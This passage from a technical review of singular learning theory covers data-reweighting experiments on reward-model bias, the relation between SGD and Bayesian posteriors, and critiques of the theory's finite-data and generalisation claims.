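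The same shifts might have a cause unrelated to λ. An "almost nested" sequence looks correct until its last two brackets, so the total count is the simplest sign that it is wrong, and training on more of these sequences gives a network practice in counting. An "almost equal" sequence usually breaks the nesting rule for much of its length while its count is only slightly off, so it gives practice in checking the nesting. Using susceptibilities to find these examples automatically is useful, but someone who saw the examples could have guessed their effects.

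### Reducing bias in reward models

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger network, a reward model. A reward model learns to score answers to a prompt from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. Developers use these scores to train language models. Reward models often give higher scores to longer or more formatted answers, even when those answers are wrong.

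They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, starting from Google's Gemma 2, on about 75,000 preference pairs. They measured bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that divides its comparisons into three groups. In the Easy group, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one. In the Normal group, the two answers match in style. In the Hard group, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

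The observables were the losses on these groups. For the first intervention, Wang and colleagues aimed for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on the other two groups. They used the patterning equation to convert this target into a weight for each training pair, then retrained the model with these weights. For a second target, they set a separate goal for each group in each of five subject areas, which gave fifteen observables.

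The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The figures for the two patterning targets are averages over five training runs. SteerRM is a rival method that suppresses formatting features in a model's activations without retraining it. Its figures come from a different reward model, the one with the largest gain in SteerRM's main tests.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
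|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three losses | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen losses | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | Not reported |

The first target raised accuracy on Hard comparisons from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, with a standard error of 1.2 points on the gain. It lowered accuracy on Easy comparisons by about as much, so the model did not become more accurate overall. One would expect this from weakening a preference for style. The gain on Hard comparisons was 36 points for chat and almost zero for code. SteerRM gained 13.2 points in a variant that, like patterning, used samples from RM-Bench itself.

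Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the pairs by the difference in length alone. This overcorrected the model, making it more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, and reduced its accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more than patterning did. The susceptibilities therefore contained useful information beyond length.

The first intervention had one severe side effect. Accuracy fell by 44 points on Easy comparisons for prompts that look dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal and preferred an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When the team reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points and the gain on Hard comparisons remained.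 This is good evidence that the low weights caused much of the side effect.

The same weights also raised accuracy on Hard comparisons in other models, without computing new susceptibilities. The gain was 16.0 points in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

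These results call for some caution because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. RewardBench 2 has independent questions, but they consulted it when choosing the target and the strength of the intervention. The method also requires a lot of compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each new target requires another training run.

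The intervention was far too strong for the linear theory to predict the size of its effect. The first target was a fall of about 1 nat in the Normal loss. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.69 nats on such comparisons, and this one was already right 71 per cent of the time, so a fall of 1 nat was probably impossible. Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs that received negative weights, which made up about 5 per cent of the pairs for the first target and 18 per cent for the second. They say the theory supplies only the direction of the change and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. They also note that a good estimate of χ does not guarantee a good estimate of its pseudoinverse, and they did not test the standard remedy, ridge regularisation.

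### Predictions about physical data

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports a test on data with a natural parameter to vary. Each example is a 16 × 16 grid whose sites are occupied with probability h, and the researchers keep only grids in which a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate such grids from data with h between 0.35 and 0.6.

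The ordinary susceptibility to h mostly reflected how well the model fitted different densities. The researchers therefore isolated the contribution of critical sites, which are those that must be occupied for a connection to exist, given the sites the model has already seen. This contribution was larger at lower h throughout training, so they predicted that a model would learn to make connected clusters faster from sparser grids. They retrained the model on data weighted towards low or high h, and the prediction was correct.

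This result also has a simple explanation. A sparse grid that happens to be connected has few alternative paths, so more of its sites are critical and the model gets more practice on them. The researchers also compared the susceptibility with measures that take less compute. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient gave as clear a prediction. The dot product between the loss gradient at each h and the gradient at critical sites had some similar structure but was also less clear.

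In a second system, a transformer predicted the motion of colliding particles. The susceptibility of its attention heads to the total collision force changed from positive to negative when its errors on colliding particles fell sharply. The whole model's susceptibility showed no such change. This result is a correlation, since the researchers did not retrain the model on different collision data. They also did not systematically test how their sampler settings affected the results in either system.

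### Singularities or ordinary linear response

The formula χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL) holds for regular and singular models alike. Statisticians had used versions of it for decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. In a regular model, as Elliott and Murfet show, the susceptibility is approximately 1/(nβ) times the classical influence function,

−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ΔL,

where H is the Hessian of the loss. Influence functions estimate how a fitted model would change if one training example had more weight. In a singular model H has no inverse, so this formula fails, but the covariance is still defined. This is a good reason to use covariances for neural networks. It does not make a successful intervention evidence that singularities matter, because the same method should also work in regular models.

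Elliott and Murfet argue that the patterns found by Baker and colleagues reveal something about higher-order geometry. They say that if a regular model's loss is exactly quadratic, its LLC does not respond to changes in the data at leading order, so structured responses are evidence of cubic terms. The linear regression example contradicts this, because its loss is exactly quadratic but the susceptibility of its excess loss, (1 − x²)/(2a²), varies between examples. Elliott and Murfet dismiss the corresponding term because it averages to zero over the training data, but every set of susceptibilities to individual examples does too. The true λ in the regression is 1/2 whatever the mixture. The susceptibility is nonzero because the observable still uses the original loss after the data have changed. Regular models can also have cubic terms, so finding them would not demonstrate a singularity.

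The reward-model result depends even less on singular geometry. The benchmark losses generally have nonzero slopes at the trained weights, so in a regular model their leading response would be the ordinary influence function. The sampler also used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, so the Gaussian pull outweighs the loss in any direction with curvature below about 170. If the losses are nearly linear over the range of the samples, the covariance in those directions is close to the product of the slopes of φ and ΔL, divided by γ. The susceptibility then mainly measures whether two gradients point the same way, and computing that directly takes far less compute. Wang and colleagues compared patterning with SteerRM and with length, but not with gradient similarity. Patterning also transferred successfully between Gemma models, which suggests that the data weights reflect properties of the preference data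 more than the exact geometry around one set of trained weights.

Only the bracket experiment relies on a difference in λ. Two solutions in a regular model of fixed size have the same λ, so the log n term would not favour either of them. The posterior would still favour the flatter solution, so ordinary curvature could explain the direction of the shift. A difference of Δλ makes the posterior odds grow with the number of examples, in proportion to n^Δλ, while a difference in curvature multiplies them by a constant. If training follows the posterior closely enough, repeating the experiment with datasets of several sizes could distinguish the two explanations.

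## Whether gradient descent behaves like the Bayesian learner in the theory

Watanabe's theorems concern a posterior over all parameter settings. In practice, an engineer runs an optimizer once, with momentum and a changing learning rate, often stops before the loss levels off, and keeps a single parameter setting. Levine notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* calls the theory's link with stages in SGD training conjectural.

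The difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning matters less for measurement than for prediction. A local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the loss around a parameter setting, regardless of how the optimizer found it. But using the theory to predict which solution training will reach, and when, requires some connection between the optimizer and the Bayesian posterior.

### When gradient noise would produce a posterior

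SGD is noisy because each minibatch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would sample a tempered posterior if this noise had the same strength in every direction and at every parameter setting. Let η be the learning rate, B the batch size and c the variance of a single example's gradient in each direction. For small η, the long-run distribution would then be proportional to

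exp(−2B L(w)/(ηc)).

The ordinary posterior contains exp(−nL(w)), so 2B/(ηc) takes the place of n. With B = 128, η = 0.01 and c = 1, 2B/(ηc) is 25,600 whatever the size of the dataset. Under these assumptions, lowering the learning rate η has the same effect as adding data does in the theory.

Near a minimum, the covariance of real gradient noise is often roughly proportional to the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, SGD then gives the weights the same variance in every curved direction, while the posterior gives them variance proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the curvature in that direction. The average excess loss under SGD therefore depends on the sum of the curvatures, whereas under the posterior it depends on the number of curved directions, which determines λ in this case.

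*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed that SGD with a well-chosen constant learning rate can approximate a posterior around an optimum. The analysis assumes a quadratic minimum, so it does not cover degenerate minima.

### Degenerate minima attract SGD and slow it down

The forum post *my impression of singular learning theory* doubts that anything draws SGD towards points where several broad basins meet. Noise can do this when the loss is a²b², which is zero along both axes. If the weights are at (a, 0) and noise pushes b away from zero, the gradient then moves a towards zero, so the weights drift towards the origin, where the axes meet.

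The strength of the drift depends on the noise. With equal Gaussian noise in all directions, as in SGLD, the average drift is proportional to 1/a and grows without limit near the centre. With noise proportional to the Hessian, the average drift is proportional to a and falls to zero there. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* proves a related result for SGLD at small learning rates: the weights drift towards higher-dimensional parts of the optimal set, and the drift grows without limit near them.

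*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations in which SGD either reaches the minimum with lower λ or gets stuck at the other one. On the loss (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴, λ is 1/2 at the left minimum and 1/4 at the right one. Almost all of 10,000 SGD runs ended at the right minimum within 500 steps, which is also where the posterior would concentrate with enough data. But on a similar loss with λ = 1/4 at one minimum and 1/6 at the other, runs that started near the λ = 1/4 minimum never left it. The gradient noise vanishes too quickly near such a flat minimum to push the weights over the barrier.

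The post also reports that runs can get trapped without a barrier. On the loss w₁⁴(w₁² + w₂²)², they stayed spread along the line w₁ = 0 instead of moving to the origin, where the posterior should concentrate. This is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because λ is 1/4 both on the line and at the origin. Only the multiplicity differs, so the posterior mass near the origin, relative to the rest of the line, grows only logarithmically with n.

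Trapping matters because the posterior in the theory can reach every region. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) describes the problem in terms of the order of two limits. Taking training time to infinity and then the noise to zero gives the low-noise posterior. Gradient descent without noise takes the limits in the opposite order, and the result can differ if training gets stuck in a local minimum.

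### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) is the main attempt to include degenerate minima. It compares the weights to a particle diffusing through porous rock, where the pores are low-loss settings, and dead ends and narrow channels slow the particle down.

A freely diffusing particle's typical distance from its starting point grows as the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that network weights often move faster than this early in training and more slowly later, with the distance R following

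R ∝ t^(1/k), where k is greater than 2.

They explain k with two quantities. The LLC, λ, describes how much low-loss volume is available. The spectral dimension, s, describes how quickly the process spreads into that volume, with the visited volume growing as t^(s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then gives k = 2λ/s. In this account, a low λ means a large low-loss region, where SGD can stay for a long time.

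To get a steady state, they summarise the local motion with a single diffusion coefficient D = ξ^(2−k), where ξ is the length scale over which they average. With the learning rate set to 1, the long-run distribution of SGD within a region is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D). Raising this distribution to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. They interpret D as correcting for the fact that SGD cannot easily reach some of the parameter settings to which the posterior gives weight.

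Several steps in the derivation are doubtful. The physical relation uses a fractal dimension, which describes how volume grows with distance, whereas λ describes how volume shrinks with the loss tolerance. For example, if the loss is w₁², nine other weights are unused, and the noise is equal in all directions, the weights diffuse freely in nine dimensions, so s = 9 and k should be 2. But λ is 1/2, so the formula gives k = 1/9.

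Hennick and De Baerdemacker's proof that one number can describe the diffusion also removes the main difference between SGD and a posterior sampler, which is that SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They assume that the noise is proportional to the Hessian, then show that the distance between this noise and uniform noise becomes small at low learning rates or large batch sizes. The distance shrinks because all the noise shrinks, but the ratio between directions stays the same, even if the noise is a thousand times stronger in one than in another.

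Even if these steps were sound, the steady-state formula requires D, and therefore λ, to be roughly constant within the region. The free energy formula is most useful for comparing regions with different λ, and the steady-state result does not show how SGD divides its runs between them. The steady-state formula also requires a steady state to exist. In their conference abstract, Hennick and De Baerdemacker restrict the claim to plain SGD and qualify the steady state with "if it exists".

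### What the diffusion experiments tested

Hennick and De Baerdemacker continued training three small language models for 1,000 steps and fine-tuned several image classifiers. The table gives some of their results. Its last column is 1/k, the exponent of the distance moved, which is 0.5 for free diffusion.

| Model and optimizer | LLC estimate | Spectral dimension s | Distance exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
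| TinyStories-1M, SGD | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M, SGD | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M, SGD | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18, SGD after Adam | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| TinyStories-1M, Adam | 32.1 | 36.6 | 0.57 |

The power law fitted the language models' movement well, with R² = 0.98 under SGD. For ResNet18 the fit was almost perfect, but the fitted power law, t^0.004, grows by only 3 per cent over the first 2,000 steps, so almost any smooth curve would have fitted.

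The theory predicts that s is at most λ, and all the SGD results in the table agree. However, they do not test λ independently, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated s by multiplying the measured distance exponent by twice the LLC estimate. The inequality therefore holds for any positive LLC estimate when the exponent is at most 0.5. The data confirm that the weights moved more slowly than in free diffusion, but not that λ is the reason.

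Their results from 50 identical networks trained on handwritten digits also suggest that λ has little effect on the movement. The LLC estimates ranged only from 18.4 to 23.8, while s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. Each LLC estimate came from a single chain of 400 samples, including the earliest ones, which Lau and colleagues advise discarding.

Weights that have reached a steady state in a bounded region stop moving farther from their starting point on average. The language models' weights were still moving away from theirs, so the runs do not show that they had reached a steady state.

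In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD directly with a posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to separate two crescents of points, using 512 examples and 500 random initialisations. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of SGLD samples. SGD reached one cluster more often than SGLD did. After the correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions were almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

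The close match is less impressive because they started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC, so the sampler could easily miss regions that SGD had never reached. They also chose ξ by comparing the theoretical SGD distribution with the observed one. A stronger test would fix ξ beforehand and start the sampler from points chosen independently of SGD.

### Comparing functions instead of parameters

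Earlier evidence concerns functions rather than the geometry of parameters. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked how often SGD finds a particular function. They trained networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even from odd, until the networks made no training errors. They defined a function as a list of predictions on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions.

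For each function, they compared the share of a million SGD runs that ended with it to its Bayesian probability. The Bayesian probability is the chance that random weights give that function, counting only weights that fit the training data. Sampling weights this way was impractical, so they estimated this probability with a Gaussian process, which describes networks of infinite width.

The two probabilities usually agreed within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the Bayesian samples. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with Adam and other optimizers, and on clothing images and film reviews. They concluded that the architecture's bias towards simple functions explains most of the generalisation,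 and that the optimizer has smaller effects.

This is good evidence that SGD and Bayesian sampling produce similar predictions on these tasks, but there are fewer independent agreements than functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so each function's probability depends mainly on how hard each of the 100 images is. If the same images are hard for both methods, the methods will agree on most functions. The experiment also does not test λ, because an infinitely wide network has no finite parameter count and the comparison ignores where the weights are.

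Later work suggests that the agreement depends on the data and the architecture. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied finite-width image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would sample at random from the settings that fit the training data. Gradient training generally had a larger advantage over such sampling with 30 training images than with 600.

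Pakman and colleagues suggest that this explains why two earlier results conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and found that randomly sampled networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that typical low-loss networks often generalised as well as trained ones.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in matrix factorisation, the answer depends on the network's width and depth. If the network is wide compared with its depth, typical solutions that fit the data generalise poorly, so good generalisation requires gradient descent. Most solutions that fit the data generalise well when the network is deep compared with its width.

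### The 2026 dispute

In the comments on a LessWrong post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Murfet, a co-author of many of the LLC papers, wrote that singular learning theory does not explain why SGD generalises in large networks. But he expects that the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning is smaller than it looks. He thinks comparing the posterior probabilities of regions will predict much of the statistics of SGD runs, although some of the more direct links proposed are false. He describes this as future work.

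Lucius Bushnaq replied to a reader that the theory covers only a special case of Bayesian learning and does not cover SGD. Another commenter called SGD "a meaningfully different thing" and questioned whether the theory is relevant even to Bayesian networks, partly because it relies on large n.

The best argument that SGD differs in kind from the Bayesian learner is computational. A large network can contain a pseudorandom function with a secret key stored in its weights. Given enough examples, the posterior would concentrate on the correct key, because it assigns probability to every setting of the weights without having to search for the right one. SGD runs in polynomial time, so if it could reliably learn such functions, it would break standard cryptography. What a network learns first under SGD can also affect what it learns next, while the posterior for a fixed dataset does not depend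 on the order of the examples.

This argument rules out a general equivalence, but it does not refute Murfet's expectation, because posterior probabilities could still predict which solution SGD finds among those it can easily reach. The toy autoencoder gives limited support for this, since its training runs reached many of the posterior's solutions, but not with the probabilities that the posterior assigns them.

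### Adam, training time and a decisive test

Most large models are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, and these have no comparable steady-state theory. Adam's adaptive steps change both the noise and the effective geometry. In the table, the Adam run of TinyStories-1M violates the bound s ≤ λ. Across the digit experiments, Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that the LLC estimate correlated strongly with the distance moved under SGD but not under Adam. Networks trained with Adam also had a lower average LLC estimate than those trained with SGD (3.1 compared with 12.5) and lower test accuracy (90.4 compared with 94.1 per cent).

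A theory of the steady state also does not predict how long training takes to reach it. Learning-rate schedules make that time harder to predict because they change the noise while the network's parameters are still changing. The largest language model in the diffusion tests had 33 million parameters and trained for only 1,000 further steps, so the tests provide little evidence about large models trained from scratch.

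A decisive test would count how often training ends in each of two solutions whose losses and learning coefficients are known. If the weights have time to settle, the log odds of solution A over solution B should be

a(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log a + a constant,

where a is the effective sample size. For the ordinary posterior, a is n. For SGD with uniform noise, it is 2B/(ηc). Suppose the losses are equal and A has a λ lower by 1.5. Cutting the learning rate tenfold should then multiply the odds of A by about 32, while adding data at a fixed learning rate and batch size should change them little.

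Researchers could run this test on the polygon autoencoder, starting half the runs at each solution and varying n, η and B separately. If the final proportions depend on the starting point, the runs have not reached a steady state, and the free energy alone cannot predict the outcome of training that lasts this long. If the proportions do not depend on the starting point, researchers could check whether the odds change with n and B/η as either version of the formula predicts. Repeating the runs with Adam would test whether the result holds for the optimizer that engineers use.

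The bracket task is a natural next step for transformers because its nesting and counting rules have the same training loss. Training many models at several learning rates would test whether the share that learns each rule changes as predicted from the rules' λ values, though those values would still be estimates.

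## Disputes over finite data, many parameters and generalisation

The free energy formula might not hold on a real dataset, even for a perfect Bayesian learner. Watanabe's theorems apply to a fixed network as the number of examples n grows without limit, but a large network can have more parameters than training examples. Critics also doubt that real loss functions have exact singularities, or that a low λ explains why networks generalise.

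### Terms that the formula leaves out

The free energy formula leaves out a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. For a fixed network, this remainder eventually becomes negligible next to λ log n. But the bound can increase with the number of parameters, so a large network may need an enormous amount of data before the remainder is negligible.

A regular model is enough to show the problem. Give each of d parameters a standard Gaussian prior, and let the loss have curvature μ in every direction around a minimum at zero. Apart from sampling noise, the free energy exceeds nL_n(w*) by exactly

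(d/2) log(1 + nμ).

For large n this is close to (d/2) log n + (d/2) log μ, and the second term is part of the remainder. If μ is 10⁻⁶ and n is 10,000, λ log n is 4.6d, while the exact value is about 0.005d. With the same μ and a billion examples, λ log n is still three times the exact value.

When the theory compares two solutions, only the difference between their remainders matters. Suppose solutions A and B fit equally well, A has the lower λ by Δλ, and the remainder favours B by C. Then A is more probable only when n exceeds exp(C/Δλ). If Δλ is 1,000, that threshold is about 22,000 examples when C is 10,000 and about 10¹³ when C is 30,000. If C grows in proportion to the number of parameters and Δλ does not grow, the required n grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

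In the 2026 LessWrong discussion about gradient descent, one commenter objected that singular learning theory concerns the limit of unlimited data, which is the opposite of having more parameters than data. Murfet replied that most of the theory's difficult mathematics deals with the gap between training loss and population loss at finite n. He agreed that the leading terms might not dominate at a given n, but said this is true of every asymptotic expansion, including the widely used Laplace approximation. In his view, we cannot determine from theory alone when such an expansion is accurate, so we have to do experiments.

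The commenter answered that one can also estimate the neglected terms by informal argument or calculate them in special cases. He guessed that networks usually start to generalise correctly at a smaller n than the formula needs, and he was most confident about this for infinitely wide networks.

He also preferred a different picture of Bayesian learning, in which the data rule out every network whose outputs miss the training labels by more than a fixed tolerance. The remaining networks all count as equally good, and they fill regions of full dimension. Within such a region λ is 0, so the log n term is the same for every solution, and the choice between them depends entirely on prior volume, which is part of the remainder in the free energy formula. Watanabe's theorems do not cover this case, because the loss jumps at the tolerance and so is not analytic.

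Murfet is right that the remainder can be large but doesn't have to be. However, the experiments so far provide little evidence about large networks. In 2023, Murfet commented on Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the formula had worked surprisingly well with few training examples in the polygon autoencoder, and that its usefulness for language models remained open. The autoencoder has only 18 parameters, and even there, including the known part of the remainder moved the predicted switch from 445 to 601 examples.

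This objection limits where the theorems are useful, without making them false. It applies even more strongly to LLC estimates, because researchers usually sample at a higher temperature than the theorems specify. The inverse temperature β multiplies n, so lowering β has the same effect as using a smaller dataset. Hoogland and colleagues explain that with β = 1/log n, a larger dataset requires smaller sampling steps, which in turn require larger minibatches and longer chains. They therefore set nβ to m/log m, where m is the minibatch size. With m = 1,024 this is about 148, whereas n/log n is about 72,000 for a dataset of a million examples. At the same λ, the average excess loss of the samples would then be about 490 times larger.

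### Singularities that are only approximate

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorems and the Bayesian description of learning, but argues that exact singularities are too fragile to describe real networks, because almost any small change to a loss function removes them. Such changes can arise when a network only approximates the function that would make its loss singular, or when its weights have limited numerical precision. With unlimited data, the loss then looks regular, apart from symmetries built into the architecture. Vaintrob thinks these symmetries are too small to explain the effects that researchers measure.

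An approximate singularity can give good predictions over a wide range of n, provided that the terms the approximation drops are much smaller than those it keeps. For example, the loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4. Adding 0.001w² raises λ to 1/2, as would adding any positive multiple of w², but the added term has little effect until n approaches a million. At 10,000 examples, n times the average excess loss under the posterior is about 0.27, close to the 0.25 for w⁴ alone. At ten billion examples it is 0.50. Vaintrob agrees that such cases exist, but says researchers should not assume them by default.

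Skalse raises a related problem for ReLU networks, whose losses have kinks. In the loss min(|x|, |y|), two valleys cross at the origin. On the square from −1 to 1, about 10 per cent of the region where the loss is below a small tolerance has both coordinates within 0.1 of zero. This share stays about the same as the tolerance shrinks, so the crossing never dominates the posterior. For the analytic loss x²y², the share is 42 per cent at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and slowly approaches 100 per cent at smaller tolerances.

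### A matrix with no gap

Vaintrob's main example is a linear network with two weight matrices whose product must match a target matrix M. The singular values of M measure how strongly it acts in each of its principal directions, and the number of nonzero singular values is its rank. The theory predicts a learning coefficient λ that depends on this rank. If some singular values are exactly zero, the prediction holds once the number of samples n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

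According to Vaintrob, the weight matrices of trained networks rarely have such a gap. Most of their singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. As n grows, the singular values become detectable one after another, and the number detectable grows as n^(1/(2α)).

The table is for a 1,000 × 1,000 target with α = 0.5 and a hidden layer of width 1,000. Here n₁ is the sample size at which the data reveal the largest singular value. The table's values come from treating all unrevealed singular values as zero and putting the resulting rank into Aoyagi's formula.

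| Sample size | Singular values revealed | λ for a target of that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10n₁ | 10 | 377,488 |
| 100n₁ | 100 | 398,750 |
| 1,000n₁ | 1,000 | 500,000 |

The true λ is 500,000, because M has full rank, but this value describes learning only when n is well above 1,000n₁. At smaller n, no single lower value applies. The 100th singular value becomes detectable at about 100n₁ and the 101st at about 101n₁, so no sample size clearly separates them. The 900 values not yet detectable at 100n₁ are also too large to ignore, since they account for 31 per cent of the sum of squares. A target of zero would have λ = 375,000. The effective value for M exceeds this by an amount that at first grows almost in proportion to n, although the theory treats λ as constant.

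Vaintrob concludes that no singular approximation predicts the free energy here, even roughly. He leaves out most of the derivation and acknowledges that the few singular values outside the power law might matter more, or that the linear network might be a poor model of learning. In the 2023 discussion he was more optimistic, expecting realistic networks to have enough data to reveal approximate singularities. In Pythia-1B, the number of constrained directions kept growing as the sampling temperature fell, which is consistent with his later view.

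Chen and Murfet offer a possible reply, although they do not address the matrix example. They argue that LLC estimates describe a simplified data distribution. If so, the singularities need to be exact only for that distribution. They expect a network to have almost no gradient for learning fine distinctions before it has learned coarse ones.

This could explain why estimates are stable at a fixed temperature. But if the patterns form a continuum, each temperature selects a different simplified distribution with its own λ. Chen and Murfet's data provide slight evidence of a continuum. In their analysis of how three tokens predict the next three, pattern 28 has a strength of 5.58 and pattern 37 a strength of 5.05. There is no large gap between these values, but two values do not establish a power law. This part of Vaintrob's objection concerns what the estimates mean more than whether the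 theorems are true.

### A mean-field account of modular addition

Vaintrob's second example is a theory of modular addition in which no singular point determines the free energy. He links to a paper without naming it, but his description matches Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). They study a network with one hidden layer of N units and a squaring activation. They train it with added Gaussian noise and weight decay until the weights reach equilibrium, so the final weights are samples from a Bayesian posterior.

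Rubin and colleagues use mean-field theory, a method from physics. In a very wide network, each hidden unit has a negligible effect on the output, so one can treat the units as independent draws from a single distribution. That distribution and the whole network's remaining error depend on each other, so they solve for both together.

For modular addition with prime P, the symmetries of the task reduce the remaining error to one number, a, whose size is the fraction of the target not yet learned. Let w_k and v_k be the strengths with which a unit's weights for the first and second numbers oscillate at frequency k. The probability of a set of weights is then proportional to exp(−S), where

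S = P[½ Σ(|w_k|² + |v_k|²) − ua² Σ|w_k|²|v_k|²] + a penalty on large weights.

The first sum comes from weight decay and favours weights near zero. The second favours units that respond to both numbers at the same frequency. Its strength, u, increases as the noise variance falls, so lowering the noise acts like adding data.

At high noise, S has its lowest minimum at zero, and all the units have small random weights. In a calculation with P = 401 and N = 1,000, a second minimum with large weights becomes equally deep when the noise variance falls to about 0.227. Some units then move to it and specialise in a frequency. This reduces the error, so the remaining units gain less from specialising, and the two minima stay equally deep as the noise falls further. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed state to droplets of water coexisting with vapour. The mixed state ends at a noise variance of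 about 0.175, when all the units have specialised and the error has fallen by 30 per cent.

According to Vaintrob, the free energy is, to first order, a sum of similar contributions from independent units. Each contribution is an integral over the whole distribution of weights, so the quantity that corresponds to λ need not be rational, although a true learning coefficient must be.

The evidence for modular addition is weaker than Vaintrob implies by saying that experiments confirm the theory's predictions. Rubin and colleagues trained networks only to learn a cubic polynomial. Those results agreed well with the theory, and the agreement improved with network size. For modular addition, they solved their equations numerically and noted that the solutions resemble weights found in earlier work. They chose the penalty on large weights partly to simplify the mathematics, and their equations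 assume that the data include all P² pairs, which leaves no unseen pairs to test generalisation.

The account does not contradict Watanabe's theorems, because it uses a different limit. Rubin and colleagues let the width grow as the fourth power of P, while the number of pairs grows as the square of P. Vaintrob expects the mean-field description to hold until n is exponentially large in the number of units, after which Watanabe's formula could apply.

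Existing LLC measurements cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. Cullen and colleagues' estimates grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, as their formula implies. But Vaintrob also expects each unit to contribute a roughly fixed amount, for a different reason.

### Measurements that do not need singularities

Vaintrob values much of the empirical work and objects mainly to how researchers interpret it. Free energy, susceptibilities and the LLC estimate are averages over a posterior and remain meaningful whether or not the loss is singular. He praises the susceptibility experiments by Baker and colleagues, the work on attention heads, and the hackathon study of modular addition that he took part in. In his view, these are good results in the thermodynamics of learning, and none of them depends on an expansion around a singularity being accurate. He suggests describing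 them in the language of physics.

This is a fair reading of the susceptibility experiments, since their central formula also holds for regular models. But this reading removes the theoretical reason for putting an LLC estimate into λ/n or λ log n.

One can check whether a single λ applies by using a standard identity from thermodynamics. Vaintrob calls the LLC estimate λ̂ a heat capacity. Strictly, the heat capacity is a² times the variance of the loss across posterior samples, where a now stands for nβ. Differentiating the average loss gives

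a² × variance of the loss = λ̂ − a(dλ̂/da).

The two quantities are equal if λ̂ does not change with temperature, as the theory predicts near a singularity. If λ̂ is still rising with a, the heat capacity is the lower of the two. Researchers could therefore test for a stable λ at a single temperature, using samples they already have, if they record the loss on a large fixed dataset, because minibatch noise would inflate the variance.

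### Whether a low λ means a simple function

Skalse's main criticism would apply even if every expansion were accurate. How a Bayesian learner generalises depends on its prior and on which function each parameter setting gives. Skalse argues that singular learning theory abstracts away from both and so cannot explain why neural networks generalise well. His example is a model with 15 parameters:

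f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions f = 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant function seems the simplest, but Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because setting four of the products to zero leaves many parameters free. A learner biased towards low λ would then tend to learn the more complicated function.

All five functions have the same λ. If the inputs vary, the loss is equivalent to a sum of squared errors in the five coefficients. The coefficients share no parameters, so their contributions to λ add up. A product of parameters contributes 1/2 whether its target is zero, as in the a²b² example, or nonzero, so the total is 5/2 for every function. If x is always 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the coefficients, and λ is 1/2 at every solution. Murfet wrote at the time that he was not sure which solution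 had the lower λ in an earlier version of the example, but λ is equal there too.

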